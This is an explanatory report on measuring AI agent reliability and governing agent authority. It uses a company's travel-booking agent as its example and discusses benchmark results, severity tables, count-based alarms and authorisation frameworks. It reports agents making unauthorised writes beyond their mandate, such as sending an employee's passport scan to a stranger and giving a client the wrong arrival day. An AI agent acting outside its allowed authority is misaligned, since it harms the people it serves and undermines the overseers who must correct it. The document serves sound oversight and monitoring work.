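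It could then rephrase the requests, for example as "my meeting's been pushed back, please sort out my travel". If the agent succeeded in 80 of the 100 new runs, its robustness to wording would be 80 ÷ 92, or 0.87.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench. They dropped another 24 τ-bench tasks that contained errors. They ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each request and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

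Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well but rephrased requests less well. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common rule violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

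The first version of the study, in February, covered 14 models. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave its outcome consistency scores as 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, but a mistake in the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. In the corrected tracker, which also includes newer models, the scores run from 55% to 87%. The team also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all added since the first version, were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

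Newer models have since replaced these too. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *ShellBench* reported on 53,100 runs by 12 models, led by GPT-6 Astra. Even the best agents failed nearly four in ten tasks, safety failures occurred in 15.7% of attempts, and results were still inconsistent. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4%, though answering questions is simpler than changing bookings.

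Rabanser and colleagues accept that they could be wrong about how much this matters. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and if the trend continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. Accuracy might also rise so far that nobody minds the remaining failures. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think it would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999%. With the company's 5,000 monthly tasks, that would mean between five failures a month and one every 20 months.

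### Why one score is not enough

Here are the 60 unauthorised writes that ran, crossed by reversibility class and severity:

| Reversibility class | Low severity | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | 35 | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| Compensable | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Recoverable only in part or at high cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Irreversible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 45 | 11 | 4 | 60 |

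The three irreversible writes matter most. One was a thank-you note to a hotel, one gave a client the wrong arrival day, and one sent an employee's passport scan to a stranger. Rating severity also reveals a harmful write that its reversibility class would have obscured, a locked airline ticket that was restorable but made an employee miss her meeting.

Suppose the company averages four of its percentages into one score: 99.4% of executed writes were authorised, 90% of attempted writes were restorable or compensable, an estimated 96% of tasks served the employee's purpose, and reviewers caught 90% of planted faults. The score is 93.85 out of 100. If a check had stopped all three irreversible writes, the score would have risen by less than 0.01. If 30 of the 60 had been irreversible and only 13 restorable, with the month's other totals unchanged, the score would have stayed the same.

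Real agents show the same problem. Two agents in the tracker each score 0.84 for overall reliability, 0.96 for compliance and 0.98 for safety. But when they broke a rule, the average severity was 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other, on a scale where 0.25 is low, 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The agents broke a rule in only about 4% of tasks, so some of the gap may be chance, but a buyer who saw only the combined scores wouldn't see the gap at all.

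The safety score has this weakness because it is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of tasks can score 0.99, and so can one that does trivial harm in 4%. But Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, and treat it as a separate hard constraint. They argue that an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

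There is still a good case for combining the metrics into a single score. A buyer can't easily compare 15 models on twelve metrics each, and a board wants to know whether this year was better than last. A supplier with twelve results can also advertise only the best three, which is harder when a fixed formula combines them. Rabanser and colleagues publish an overall score for such comparisons and let users change the weights.

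That is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, provided the buyer also looks at the parts. The tracker's most robust agent scores 0.99 for robustness but completes only half of its tasks. But a score makes a poor limit, because someone has to act when the agent crosses it. If the score falls from 93.85 to 92.9, the company can't tell from that whether to phone the airline, give its reviewers a rest or withdraw the agent. If the board wants a score, the company should print the number of irreversible unauthorised writes next to it, so that good results elsewhere can't offset them.

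### Block, ask, allow or suspend

The company can respond to a proposed write by blocking it, asking a person, or allowing and logging it. The crossed labels suggest a rule for each case:

| Proposed write | Within the mandate | Outside the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Allow and log | Ask |
| Compensable | Allow and log up to a cost limit, then ask | Ask |
| Recoverable only in part or at high cost | Ask | Block |
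| Irreversible, low severity | Allow and log | Ask |
| Irreversible, medium or high severity | Ask | Block |

Before adopting such a table, the company should work out how many requests it will produce. The 600 writes a month in the "only in part" class all need a decision. If half of the 400 irreversible writes are low-severity, another 200 need one, and perhaps 200 compensable writes exceed the cost limit. Adding all 150 out-of-mandate attempts gives at most 1,150 requests, slightly fewer than the 1,200 that reviewers handle now, and more of them would be about writes that matter.

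The table has no effect on tools where the company observes its check without enforcing it, which is how the 60 writes got through. The company should enforce the check first on tools that can send messages or documents externally.

The company can tighten or loosen the limits in the table based on the results of the consistency test. If repeated runs of multi-city trips often disagree, it might ask about every flight change on those trips, even cheap ones. Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if nobody reviews its work.

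Suspending the agent means withdrawing its write access until someone finds the cause of a problem. This makes sense when the fault probably affects more than one task, such as after a bad update, or when an airline's records include a change that is missing from the company's log. But if the agent has moved a team's flights and not yet its hotel rooms, suspending it can leave twelve people with nowhere to sleep. The company should therefore stop giving the agent new tasks immediately and hand each unfinished task, with its action record, to a person.

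Nobody has established the best thresholds for these responses. Rabanser and colleagues list how to set them as an open research question, since false alarms reduce users' trust and missed alarms allow harm. They suggest that thresholds that account for reversibility and the risk already built up in a session could work better than fixed ones, but they have not tested this.

### An alarm for unauthorised writes

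Suppose that 60 unauthorised writes is the usual monthly figure. The count will vary by chance even if the agent stays the same, so the company needs to know how large a rise is worth investigating. If the events follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a steady average rate, the standard deviation is the square root of the average:

√60 = 7.75, so the limit is 60 + 3 × 7.75 = 83.2.

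The alarm goes off at the 84th unauthorised write, without waiting for the end of the month. Three standard deviations is a convention from industrial quality control, and the company can choose another multiple if false alarms are cheap or missed ones expensive. This is how the limit of 83 performs in a single month:

| True monthly average | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 60 (no change) | 0.2% |
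| 70 | 6% |
| 80 | 34% |
| 90 | 75% |
| 100 | 95% |

A false alarm would occur about once in 500 months, but if the true average rose by a third, to 80, the company would miss the increase in the first month about two times in three. Counting by the week gives an earlier warning of a sudden jump but is less sensitive to a moderate one. With 14 events in a usual week, the weekly limit is 25, or 80% above normal, compared with about 40% for the monthly limit.

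A count of fewer than 37 events, which is more than three standard deviations below the average, also deserves attention. The agent may have improved, but the logging may have broken, or reviewers may have started approving everything.

The Poisson calculation requires several things to be true:

- The events are independent. If one botched team booking typically produces four unauthorised writes, 60 writes come from about 15 incidents, and the standard deviation is 4 × √15, or 15.5. A limit of 83 would then give a false alarm about one month in twelve. The company can count affected tasks instead of writes, or set the limit from the spread of past months.
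- The amount of work is steady. In a month with 12,000 attempted writes instead of 10,000, the expected count is 72 and the limit should be 97.
- The rules and the check stay the same. A stricter travel policy can raise the count overnight.
- The average is well known. A single month with 60 events is compatible with a true average anywhere from 46 to 77, so the company needs about a year of data before it can rely on the limit.

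A quick way to test whether past monthly counts fit a Poisson distribution is to compare their average with their variance. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, so a variance several times the average means that the events cluster or the rate drifts.

An alarm based on a judge model can go off because the judge has changed, even if the agent hasn't. With 400 flags in a usual month, the limit is about 460. In the earlier example, a two-point fall in the judge's specificity raised the flags to 496, although the agent was no worse. Before suspending anything, the company should also rerun the judge on its fixed set of old records to check whether the judge has changed.

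A count-based alarm does not suit irreversible unauthorised writes. With an average of three a month, the same formula sets the limit at 3 + 3 × √3, or 8.2, so the company would do nothing about the first eight in a month. Even one, such as a passport scan sent to a stranger, is enough reason to investigate. Someone should therefore review every such write on the day it occurs, which is little work at three a month.

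### Authority that changes with the evidence

Exceeding a limit can trigger an investigation and also change what the agent is allowed to do. Two frameworks from 2026 describe how to make such changes.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes an authorisation profile for each agent in each workflow. Its seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, the setting it works in, its authority, the controls that enforce it, the evidence required, monitoring, and sign-offs. The authority section includes a register of actions with serious legal, financial or other consequences. For each action, the organisation records why it matters, whether someone can reverse it, who approves it, and where to escalate it if there is a problem.

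An agent starts with narrow authority. To get more, it has to pass a "promotion gate", a set of results agreed in advance. It has to be authorised again after incidents, drift, new tools or a change of scope. For the travel agent, the gate for raising the fare cap from $200 to $400 might be three months with no irreversible unauthorised writes and at least 95% of test requests handled correctly every time.

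The profile comes from workshops, working groups and interviews with practitioners, and the World Economic Forum calls it an early contribution towards a standard. It presents faster deployment and lower risk as intended outcomes of the framework, but includes no measurements showing that the framework achieves them.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026), Shajari has software adjust the agent's authority. The principal sets a ceiling, and the agent's authority at any moment depends on which evidence still applies. Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. If the company tested version 3.2 of its travel agent and then installs version 3.3, the test result is still valid, but it is about a different agent. The software could let version 3.3 propose flight changes but not make them until someone repeats the test.

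Each change in authority gets a new number, and every approved action carries the number in force when it was approved. If the travel agent's authority shrinks while an approved flight change is waiting in a queue, the numbers no longer match, and the software rejects the flight change until it is approved again.

Shajari tested this in a trading program with a simulated broker:

| Test | Result |
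|---|---|
| The market enters conditions outside those in which the agent was evaluated | The limit falls from $10,000 live orders to $1,000 proposals that need human approval, and recovers when conditions return to normal |
| Two policies receive the same evidence | One ends live trading, while the other allows orders up to $5,000 |
| Someone changes the dashboard's colour theme | Authority stays the same |
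| An order approved before a cut in authority arrives after it | The software rejects it before it reaches the broker |

These tests show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent losses, and Shajari doesn't claim that they do. The tests didn't involve a real broker or authority that grows with a good record. They also didn't include cuts to authority triggered by the agent's own behaviour, which would matter most to the travel company. The results also depend on the software noticing each relevant change.

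In Shajari's market test, authority was restored automatically once conditions recovered. The World Economic Forum wants a person to review changes to an agent before they take effect. For the travel company, a reasonable compromise is to let software reduce authority immediately but require a person to restore it. Reducing authority by mistake takes up some staff time, but if it is restored too soon, the agent could send out another passport.

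### Who needs which reading

The people and organisations affected by the agent can do different things about a problem, so they need different readings:

| Who | Readings | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The crossed tables, alarm counts, consistency results and the error rates of its instruments and reviewers | Change the mandate, the checks or the model, or suspend the agent |
| Principal | What changed in her own task, what it cost, how long she can still undo it, and what the agent left unfinished | Correct the result in time |
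| Service | Whose agent is acting, the task number, whom to contact, and how many of its requests failed or were duplicates | Trace or block one agent without blocking the rest |
| Auditor | The rules in force at the time, the action records, the validation samples, and what the company did after each alarm | Check the company's figures independently |

The employee needs to see "arrives Wednesday 18:40, free to cancel until tomorrow at noon" so that she can check whether her own flight is right. The company's 0.61% rate of unauthorised writes is little use to her for that. The airline does not need to know why she is travelling.

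The World Economic Forum assigns two separate roles within the operator: an operations owner supervises the agent live, and a risk owner makes decisions about its authority. The two may disagree about whether an alarm justifies suspending the agent during a busy week, so the Forum recommends settling beforehand who decides.

Auditors should draw their own random sample of records, since a company that picks the sample can leave out its worst tasks. They should also see every irreversible unauthorised write, because a sample of 100 tasks from the month's 5,000 would probably contain none of the three. They should read the alarm history too. If the count passed 83 in four months of the year and the company raised the limit each time, they should ask what evidence it had for doing so.
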